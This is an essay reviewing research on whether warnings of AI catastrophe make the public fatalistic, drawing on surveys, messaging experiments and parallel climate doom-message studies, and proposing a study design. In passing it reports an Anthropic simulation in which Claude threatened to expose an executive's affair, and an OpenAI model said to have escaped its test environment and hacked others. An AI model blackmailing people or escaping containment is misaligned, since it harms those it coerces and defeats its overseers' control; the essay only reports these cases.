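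Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition. The researchers gave them a link to it at the end of the survey, and only about 3% of the sample signed, although signing took a few clicks.

Fatalism could explain some of that gap, since a person may approve of a petition but think it will change nothing. But practical obstacles could explain most of it. The researchers wanted to show the link straight after the question, but the polling company wouldn't allow it, so people saw the link only after finishing a long questionnaire, when they were ready to leave. The researchers also couldn't match signatures on Change.org to survey answers, so they couldn't check whether people who didn't sign were more fatalistic than those who did.

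### Why so few people act

Public protest has attracted far fewer people than a petition would. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a protest over AI in London, a city of some nine million. Two months earlier, 85% of British adults surveyed by the Compass researchers had said they wanted stronger laws.

Fatalism would produce small numbers like this, but so would low salience, which means that an issue ranks low among the problems people want solved. When the UK AI Compass asked which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the health service and 11% jobs, while AI was in the low single digits. AI ranks almost as low among American voters, 6% of whom put it among their top two issues in The Argument's poll. Someone who wants AI regulated but cares much more about lower rent may take no political action on AI without being fatalistic about it.

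Low salience may partly reflect fatalism, though. When asked for their top issues, people may name problems they think a government can fix. A voter who is convinced that nobody can stop AI might therefore leave it off her list and be counted as not caring much about it. Pollsters could check for this by asking people who leave AI out why they did so.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are part of the problem. They note that such warnings have been prominent since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and that a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, attracted worldwide coverage. Yet concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% in various polls, and few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late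 August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides of people who had confided in chatbots.

They offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. None of these is fatalism, because a person who has shut out the message or finds it far-fetched hasn't yet considered whether anyone could prevent the catastrophe.

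Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the argument that fear of death makes people shut out warnings. They count *The Day After* (1983), a television film that showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear war, among the films that mobilized the public, although fear of death should have hurt it too. They attribute its success to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to the millions who remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Those memories may explain why nuclear war felt real, but they don't explain why viewers tolerated the reminder of death. The film's success suggests that the remoteness of AI catastrophe is a bigger obstacle than fear of death.

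A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

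This method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could finish last and still persuade people to write to a legislator, just less often than one about jobs. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything. Two of the four researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, and the paper argues for a campaign built on everyday harms. Their affiliation and the paper's advocacy are reasons to look for confirmation from other researchers.

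In the British dial tests, a message about keeping advanced AI under human control scored lowest of the five both at the start (53.9) and when the recording ended (66.1). But people liked it better once they had thought about it. In a rating after the recording, the Alarmed Populists gave it 77, just below the 79 they gave the proposal for a regulator. The objections in the focus groups were mostly about whether the danger was real, and two participants who objected did not sound resigned. One woman called the message scaremongering and compared it with the fears about computers in the year 2000, and another said that people could simply pull the plug out.

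Even a person who believes the warnings and thinks rules would work may do nothing, because she will benefit from the rules whether or not she helps to win them. Economists call this free riding. Omar's letter, one of a million, would cut the risk by 0.00005 of a percentage point and take him half an hour. Anyone who weighs only his own gains and losses will usually leave the letter to somebody else. Free riding applies to nearly every political cause, so it can explain why few people act on AI but not why fewer act on AI than on immigration.

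People also need a movement, party or leader to support. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation get little attention in party platforms and parties' social media in Europe and the United States, which gives people little to vote for. None of the participants in the five British focus groups could name anyone they trusted on AI. In Trippenbach's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

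A lack of organizations can't be the whole explanation, because Battiston's team gave a petition to people who had just said they would sign it, and most of them didn't. But the petition may have looked hopeless. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each one so that nobody would worry about being identified, and a doubtful person has good reason to think that signing a petition with 30 names is a waste of time.

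Free riders and fatalists may both stay home, but they should respond differently to news about other people. Suppose an organizer tells a random half of her mailing list that an unusually large crowd will come to a meeting on AI. Free riders should feel less needed and be more likely to stay home. Fatalists who stayed away because they thought the public could never move a government should be more likely to come. A rise in attendance would be ambiguous, because some people just enjoy a crowd. A fall would mean that at least some of the people who stay home think the cause can win without them.

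## Experiments that exposed people to alarming messages about AI

Several researchers have randomly chosen who receives an alarming message about AI. This design can show whether the message makes people fatalistic, which a poll can't do because people who have heard such messages may already have differed from everyone else. Other researchers have questioned an audience before and after it heard a warning. Most of these studies measured how much more people worried, and hardly any asked whether people still thought that something could be done.

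### The Doomsday condition

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou of New York University and three colleagues, found that describing AI in human terms ("the model thinks") makes little or no difference to what readers believe about it. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another group, the "Doomsday condition", excerpts from three frightening articles. These were a Center for AI Safety white paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

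The participants were Americans without a computer science background, recruited online between January and May 2026. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou's team dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 97 of the 100 people in the Doomsday group. The other participants read one of four packets of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The table gives the change in the average score on three five-point scales.

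| Question | Doomsday articles | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The evidence is strong that opinions changed on AI's effect on society and on safety testing. Hou's team calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions on AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and about 37 times more probable for safety testing. Views on who is responsible when AI does harm, and on whether AI will replace human workers in general, changed little.

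Compared with the neutral packets, the frightening articles probably raised fear of losing control by between 0.15 and 0.6 points, although the last row of the table shows a fall. Scores fell in every group because the questions changed, and they fell least among the Doomsday readers. Before reading, people rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated more drastic ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The safety-testing questions changed too, but the neutral readers' scores on them rose, so the Doomsday articles probably lowered confidence in testing by more than the 0.32 in the table.

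Confidence in testing is this experiment's closest measure of fatalism, because it concerns response efficacy. The articles lowered that confidence while making AI seem more harmful, a combination that leads to fear control in Witte's model. But the readers had just learned that Claude resorted to blackmail in a simulation and that other companies' models behaved similarly, so they had some reason to trust testing less. Someone who loses confidence in testing may also want a ban instead, but Hou's team did not ask about bans or laws, or whether anything else could prevent a catastrophe.

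The team also didn't ask whether readers believed the articles, and the design left little room for avoidance because people received $16.50 for finishing and had to read closely to pass comprehension tests. The test results are weak evidence that fear didn't make people skim, since 97% of the Doomsday group passed, compared with 81% to 96% of the people who read neutral packets. But blackmail may be easier to remember than an explanation of neural networks.

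Hou's team chose risky subjects for this condition partly because of an earlier framing experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Science Communication, 2025). Hou's team cites it as evidence that emphasizing risk can change how people see AI. As its title indicates, the experiment measured support for developing AI. This differs from fatalism, since a person can turn against AI development whether or not they believe anyone could stop it.

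### Concern is easy to raise

Other studies have found that people become more concerned after reading a short text. In a typical example, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story was about an identifiable victim, apparently because readers found such stories more vivid.

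In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% reported that they were more concerned and 80% that they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weak evidence that the material changed people's views, because there was no comparison group and people judged for themselves how far they had changed. Someone already worried might well tick "more concerned" to show that they agreed. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of the American and Dutch public, asked its questions both before and after the message, but it too gave everyone the same kind of treatment, so it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of being asked twice.

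The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common objection that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This is also mild evidence that the stories did not make people resigned about AI as a whole, which should have lowered their concern about present harms too.

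These results don't show whether the concern was useful, because Ruth, who thinks nothing can help, and Omar, who writes to his representative, would both have reported being more concerned.

### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

Many warnings of AI catastrophe include a date. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University used a forecast about jobs to test whether a nearer date alarms people more. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace people in a wide range of work from software engineering to nursing, to arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no forecast. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and reported how worried they were and which policies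 they supported.

According to the published abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, participants who had seen a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than those who had not, but their views on policy were the same.

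Press accounts give a different impression and disagree with each other. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one. The abstract ranks neither date above the other.

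One explanation is that a significant result for one group but not another doesn't show that the two groups differ. Each group had about 610 people, so a difference from the control group has to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.09. Only the first would be significant, but the 0.04 gap between them could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that any forecast worried people a little and that the date made no reliable difference.

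### Is doubt about near dates defensive?

Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the 2060 forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, some people rejected the earlier dates, though it is unclear whether they did so to protect themselves from an unpleasant thought.

The doubters had good reasons. In March 2024 the year 2026 was less than three years away. Even if the technology had been ready, schools and hospitals would have had to buy it, and regulators and unions would have had a say. As of October 2026 most teachers and nurses are still at work, although the forecast looks less far-fetched for software engineers than it did in March 2024. Being right doesn't prove that the doubters reasoned well, since a person can reject a forecast out of fear and be right by luck.

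Ordinary doubt about the nearer forecast would also explain why a distant date might worry people as much as a near one. Suppose one reader in ten believes the 2026 forecast and one in two believes the forecast for 2060. Each person who believes the first has more to worry about, but five times as many believe the second, so average worry could be the same without anyone being in denial.

If the doubt is defensive, people whose own jobs are most exposed should doubt the near forecast more than equally well-informed people with safer jobs. People might also accept the forecast for everyone's job except their own. Menon and Zhang asked about both, but workers who exempt their own jobs may know those jobs better. The cleanest test would give some people a welcome forecast from the same experts for the same year, such as that AI will help to cure most cancers by 2026. Doubting only the jobs forecast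 would suggest defensiveness, whereas doubting both equally would suggest distrust of near dates.

Menon and Zhang did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine how credible people found the experts. Until someone does, sensible doubt is the better explanation because it accounts for the results without assuming any fear. ScienceBlog's account also hints that people paid little attention to the dates. It describes worry about losing a job within the next decade, but someone who believed a forecast of 2060 would have no reason to worry about that.

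The lack of effect on policy support is just as hard to interpret. People may have thought the policies wouldn't work, which would be a kind of fatalism, or they may not have believed the forecast, or they may have settled their views on a basic income long ago. Zhang had found the same pattern in three earlier experiments, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), in which making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

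In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a warning that came with promises to protect workers did increase demand for political action. The experts in Menon and Zhang's experiment only made a prediction. The promises may explain the different results, but so may the rest of the text or the fact that Battiston's team also surveyed Germans and Italians.

### A book talk at Harvard

The experiments so far used text on a screen, and Menon and Zhang's was about jobs. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who spent an hour listening to the case that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics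 teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if nobody outside the companies does much to stop them. People picked one of seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

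That overstates how far people moved. The ranges in the middle are 20 points wide, so the median can jump by 20 points when only a few people cross a boundary. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 went up and 6 went down. How far people moved depended on how much they had heard about the subject before:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
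|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. The fall among the experts means very little, since it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. They asked about familiarity only after the event, when listeners who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

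The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from people answering the same question twice, or from their sense of what the speaker would like to see. Anonymous answers reduce the second problem but don't remove it. The audience chose to attend a talk with a very alarming title, and even before it began their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although those researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study, so he was measuring how persuasive his own talk was.

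Forty people answered only the first survey. Some probably had unrelated reasons, but others may have left early or ignored the second survey because they found the talk unbearable or ridiculous, and their answers would matter most to a study of avoidance and denial. If all 40 kept their original estimates, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

After the talk, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. This is some evidence against a fatalistic reaction, because people who had concluded that nothing can help would have little reason to move in that direction. But agreeing with such a statement takes no effort, and nobody at the event was asked to do anything.

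Kestin and Soares came close to measuring fatalism directly. They asked listeners about the risk if companies go largely unimpeded, which is one of the two probabilities that separate Ruth from Omar. If they had also asked about the risk if governments intervene forcefully, they could have counted the listeners who gave the same answer to both questions and seen whether there were more of them after the talk.

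### People who would not have come to the talk

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people shut out reminders of death, so they would not expect the Harvard result to hold for the general public. They think AI safety advocates overlook this tendency because the advocates are unusually able to think about extinction and keep working. The Harvard result can't refute their argument, because people who shut out such thoughts would be unlikely to have attended the talk.

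*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, includes one of the few questions that measure disbelief. The researchers randomly assigned each AI expert one of four readings on AI safety and asked before and after whether catastrophic risks are overstated. If the readings had provoked denial, more experts should have agreed afterwards. Slightly fewer did, and slightly more thought that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Experts have usually made up their minds already, as the Harvard figures also suggest, so these results are weak evidence of how people outside the field would react.

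Focus groups suggest that the order of points in a message about AI risk matters. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious showed such messages to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophes. The firm found that this sequence won support for safety guardrails in all four groups. But a message that argues for guardrails contains a remedy, so the result doesn't show how people react to warnings of catastrophe that offer none.

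The main gap in the research is that none of these experiments both warned people of AI catastrophe and measured whether they would act. Hou's team measured confidence in one remedy but offered people nothing to do. Battiston's team offered people a petition, and Granulo's team asked about willingness to take part in politics, but both used messages about jobs. Kestin and Soares used an actual warning of AI catastrophe but asked only about risk, confidence and priorities. None of the studies asked people whether they felt hopeless.

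### A study that could settle the question

An experiment testing whether doom messages cause fatalism needs at least four groups to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the remedy.

| Group | Doom message | Account of how a treaty could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No, an article of the same length on another AI subject | No |
| Doom only | Yes | No |
| Doom and remedy | Yes | Yes |
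| Remedy only | No | Yes, presented as a way to make AI safer in general |

The researchers should use several doom messages by different authors and assign each person one at random. Otherwise a result might be due to one badly written article. A week before showing the messages, they should ask people, in a survey on many subjects, how much they have heard about AI risk and whether they plan to do anything about it. Asking in advance avoids the problem with the Harvard question on familiarity, and recording people's plans lets the researchers see who drops them.

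After the reading, the researchers would measure each response separately:

| Response | Measure |
|---|---|
| Fatalism | Probability of catastrophe with a serious effort to prevent it and without one, plus the draft items on inevitability and powerlessness |
| Resignation | Whether people send a letter to their representative that appears on the next screen, and whether those who don't send it think it would be pointless |
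| Avoidance | Whether people choose to read more about AI risk or an equally long article on a dull subject, for the same pay |
| Disbelief | How credible people find the doom message, compared with a pleasant forecast about AI that has equally good evidence behind it |

A doom message that works will raise both probabilities, and that alone is pessimism. Suppose a reader's estimate of the risk moves from 10% without the effort and 5% with it to 60% and 30%. She has become much more pessimistic, but she still thinks the effort would halve the risk. She would have become a fatalist if both estimates had moved to 60%. The researchers should therefore look at what share of the risk each person thinks the effort would remove.

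The letter has to appear on the screen immediately, because most people who told Battiston's team they would sign did not go on to open the link. The researchers should also record who sends the letter, which Battiston's team couldn't do, and let participants stop reading the alarming message without losing their pay. Anyone who quits partway is showing the behavior the study is meant to detect, so the analysis should keep them in their randomly assigned group.

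The letter decides how many people the study needs. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

n = 16 × variance / difference²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average share who say yes. Suppose that 3% of the control group send the letter, about the share who signed Battiston's petition, and that the doom message cuts this to 2%. Then p is 0.025, the variance is about 0.024, and n is 16 × 0.024 / 0.01², or about 3,900. Four groups of 4,000 make 16,000 people, about 40% more than the 11,418 in Battiston's study.

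A study with 4,000 people per group would also be large enough for the questionnaire measures. Scores in standard deviations have a variance of 1, so a study of that size could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. By the same rule, a comparison of two groups as small as the 97 Doomsday readers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. A doom message could make many people a little more fatalistic and still produce a much smaller difference than that.

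A follow-up survey about two months later is worth running because the differences in opinion in Battiston's study had disappeared by then. About a quarter of that sample returned for the second survey. If the same share returned here, each group would still have about 1,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations.

If the doom-only group is more fatalistic than the control group and sends fewer letters, while the group that also read about the treaty shows neither effect, then doom messages cause fatalism and a remedy prevents it. If the doom-only group rates catastrophe as more likely than the control group does, but expects the effort to remove as much of the risk and sends at least as many letters, the messages cause pessimism without resignation. People might also become more fatalistic but send just as many letters, because writing one takes only a minute.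 The researchers would then need to test a more demanding task, such as attending a meeting, before concluding that fatalism does no harm.

No single experiment can reproduce the effect of years of warnings. By September 2026 most Americans had followed news about AI companies' calls for a slowdown, so even the control group would include many people who had already heard a doom message and perhaps given up. The experiment would miss any effect the warnings had already had on them. The researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting extra people who had heard little about AI risk, the group that shifted most in the Harvard study. Because the doom-only group would spend two months with a frightening message and no remedy, the researchers should send them the article on the treaty after the follow-up.

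## Experiments and surveys on climate doom messages

Climate researchers have run experiments that research on AI lacks, in which people read a warning of catastrophe and then get a chance to do something about it. Climate change is the closest well-studied case because it threatens the whole world and one person can do almost nothing about it. Campaigners and scientists have argued for years over whether "doomism", the message that it is too late to prevent catastrophe, leads people to give up. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) reports that some scholars warn that purely frightening messages make climate change look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others think that people who lose sight of the threat will feel safe and do nothing.

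### Whether climate fatalists do less

In 2019 Mayer and Smith tested whether people who think climate change is unstoppable do less about it. They used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, one of them from the European Union's regular opinion polling. They defined fatalism as the belief that climate change can't be stopped, together with the feeling that one can't make a difference, and left out people's general outlook on life, which some of the health scales measure. They also considered trust, which researchers widely regard as important for collective action. They measured behavior with one simple indicator rather than a list of actions, because people in poorer countries may not be able to afford solar panels, whatever they believe.

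People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behavior and to be willing to pay to address it. People who thought it unstoppable were less likely to have done so or to be willing to pay, and fatalism also weakened the link between seeing the danger and responding to it. To illustrate with invented numbers, 60% of alarmed people and 30% of unalarmed people might be willing to pay if they aren't fatalists, compared with 40% and 25% among fatalists. The gap between alarmed and unalarmed people would then be 15 points among fatalists instead of 30. Witte's model predicts this interaction between threat and efficacy, but Shen and Dillard did not find it in the meta-analyses they reviewed.

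As in the cancer surveys, fatalism may be an excuse rather than a cause, since someone who doesn't want to pay more for gasoline can say that nothing will help. One of the two surveys had a response rate of only 37.7%. Someone who calls climate change "unstoppable" may also mean either that cutting emissions no longer works or that governments will never cut them. Ruth and her sister differ over AI in the same way, and both would count as fatalists here.

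Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), an opinion piece, describes a study that distinguished pessimism from fatalism. The researchers classed agreement that "most people are unwilling to take individual action" as constructive doubt, and agreement that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature" as fatalistic doubt. They also asked how likely people were to contact officials, sign petitions and support policies such as limits on carbon emissions. Constructive doubt was associated with greater willingness to do these things, and fatalistic doubt with less.

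One flaw in the Mother Nature statement is that people who think the warming is natural would agree with it, though they reject the warning rather than despair over it. In autumn 2025, YouGov found that between 14% and 22% of people in several Western European countries thought the climate was changing but not because of human activity.

### How many people think it is too late

Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* reports a 2021 survey of 20,000 people in 27 countries, in which 20% of those under 35 thought it was "too late to fix" the climate crisis. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) sorted English people aged 50 and over into five groups by their answers about climate risk, and labeled 11.1% "risk-aware but fatalistic". Another 5.8% were dismissive of the risk, 21.5% were uncertain, and the remaining three-fifths were engaged to some degree.

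These figures don't show that young people are more fatalistic than older people, because the questions were different. Someone who thinks the world has already missed its temperature targets may say it is too late to fix the crisis but still want to cut emissions.

Researchers who count online posts get higher figures. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* (2025), a study of Spanish-language digital media, classified 29% of users' responses as "catastrophic thinking or fatalism". That category combines people who expect the worst with people who think nothing can prevent it, and people who write about their climate anxiety online are not representative of the public. A 32-year-old man quoted in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* (2026) was fatalistic about people rather than physics: "Humans are incapable of changing."

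*Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* (2024) followed a deliberative mini-public, a small group of citizens who meet to study and discuss an issue. As members learned what it would take to reach net zero, the point at which removals balance remaining emissions, they tended to become more pessimistic about getting there, though not all did. The researchers think this may be because members distrusted the state but recognized that nobody else could do the job. The study had too little numerical data to test this explanation, and no comparison group. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Restoring Human Progress* (2026) describes a similar mood across the G7 countries, where people care about climate change but many are losing confidence that progress is possible or will be fair.

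If the same pattern holds for AI, a citizens' assembly on AI risk could leave its members better informed and less hopeful, especially in Britain, where distrust of the government on AI is already high.

People can dwell on a threat without giving up on addressing it. *From eco-consciousness to apathy* (2025) presents a questionnaire on coping with climate change that groups the statement "I've been thinking about the climate change issues again and again" with planning what to do and talking with friends and family about how to help. A researcher who treated constant worry about AI as a symptom of resignation would therefore probably misclassify some of the most active people. People also tune out for reasons other than fear. According to *Climate change boredom* (2026), people who believe strongly in climate change are less bored by the subject, so some of those who tune out may never have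 found the threat convincing.

### Hopeful messages and gloomy ones

Emissions did not grow in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether such good news would motivate people to do more. In a preliminary study of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to both motivation and the feeling that one can make a difference, while hope was only weakly related to either.

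In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting global emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated than those who read the pessimistic one. The main reason for expecting the optimistic message to work was that it would raise people's sense of efficacy, but it did not.

The optimistic message told readers that the problem was already shrinking, which gave them a reason to relax, and it did not explain how a remedy works. The pessimistic message described slow progress but did not claim that nothing can be done. The experiment therefore supports the view that pessimism can motivate people, but it doesn't test fatalism.

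Other experiments favor hopeful messages. Among 308 supporters of Canadian environmental groups, negative messages, such as one declaring "code red for humanity", could be less mobilizing than positive ones, even when people then had the chance to take a specific and effective action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports Feinberg and Willer's finding that apocalyptic endings to news articles made some readers more skeptical about global warming. The samples are small and the outcomes varied, so it is hard to tell whether the messages, the audiences or the measures account for the conflicting results.

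### One doom message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on the same four outcomes. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was an illustrated doom message, which told readers who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Readers also rated their fear, anger, helplessness and other emotions before and after reading it.

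Everyone then rated four statements about climate change, such as that it is a global emergency, and nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transportation. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching 60 numbers per page for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished.

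| Outcome | Effect of the doom message, compared with the novel | Best result among the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Somewhere between no clear change and +2.3 points | +2.3 points, from making climate change feel close to home |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Somewhere between no clear change and +2.6 points | +2.6 points, from writing a letter to a future generation |
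| Willingness to share on social media | +12.1% | +12.1%, from the doom message itself |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | Fewer trees | None of the 11 did better than the novel |

The gain in sharing is strong evidence against widespread defensive avoidance, because people who wanted to keep climate change out of mind would be unlikely to post about it. But sharing takes one click, participants were asked only whether they were willing to share, and the analysis left out the third of the sample who don't use social media. The post was also about a remedy, and passing on a remedy is an easy form of danger control.

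Tree planting fell, which looks more like resignation. Vlasceanu's team suggests that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. The team estimates that the 333,333 trees participants earned will one day absorb as much carbon dioxide each year as is emitted to power 1,260 American homes. The eight trees that one person could earn would therefore offset about 3% of the emissions from powering one home. Someone who had just read about civilization in ruins could easily think that planting them isn't worth the trouble, and still believe that governments could solve the problem. If the message had convinced people that nothing at all would help, average support for climate policy should have fallen too, and it didn't.

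The time the exercises took may also explain the drop in planting. Those that reduced planting took the longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey have less patience for searching numbers. Participants who read the novel only had to stay on the page for ten seconds. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other messages increased planting, although some exercises still reduced it. About half of all participants finished all eight pages, so the task could not measure any extra effort they might have made.

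The averages combine audiences that responded differently. Among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate (0 to about 65 on the 100-point scale), the doom message lowered support for climate policy. Few participants were in that range, and average belief was 85.7. But even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change became more willing to share the post.

### A second look at effort

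Some participants in the same project then did another task, in which helping took no extra time. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, analyzed data from 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, Britain and the United States. In each of 24 rounds, people chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds to earn a larger donation. Half the rounds benefited a charity that cuts carbon emissions and half a charity that feeds the hungry.

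People who had read the novel worked harder for the food charity than for the climate charity. Those who had read the doom message showed no preference, because their choices shifted toward the climate charity by about 3 percentage points. This seems to contradict the result for trees, but the evidence is weak.

The p-value for the doom message was 0.036. If none of the 11 exercises had any effect, there would still be a roughly 43% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. When Cutler's team fitted a model of how much each person discounted a donation for the effort it took, the doom message had no reliable effect. Two other exercises passed both tests, one that described climate disasters in the participant's own region and one that presented protecting the environment as patriotic.

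The 3 points are also a difference between two charities, so they would appear whether the doom message made people work harder for the climate or less for the hungry.

The exclusions matter most for a study of resignation. Cutler's team dropped 1,924 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, about a third, because they failed to choose in time in more than 20% of the rounds. Resting earned a small donation and missing a round earned nothing, so people who lost heart and stopped responding would be more likely than others to be excluded. Many of the 1,924 were probably just distracted, but Cutler's team thinks that excluding inattentive people might explain why it found positive effects where Vlasceanu's team found negative ones.

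### Evidence and remedies that people can see

People can see some effects of climate change for themselves. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Hidden Consensus on Climate Change* (2026) notes that opinion on climate depends partly on people's experience of risks, including the weather. This may be why the most effective way to strengthen belief in the 63 countries was to describe two recent disasters near participants, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans, and ask how climate change would affect their families.

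An AI version of this exercise could describe AI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, as Engagious recommends. It would probably raise concern about losing control of AI, but it would do less to convince people that AI could cause extinction. People can experience a small example of the harm that climate scientists predict, such as a heat wave, while a hacking incident is at most a step toward extinction.

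Climate change and AI differ more in their remedies than in the evidence. People know what a wind turbine is, and the climate policies in the 63-country study got average support of 72.2 out of 100. Few people could explain how an AI treaty would work or be enforced. People who hear a doom message about AI are therefore less sure that a remedy exists, which in Witte's model makes them more likely to turn to fear control.

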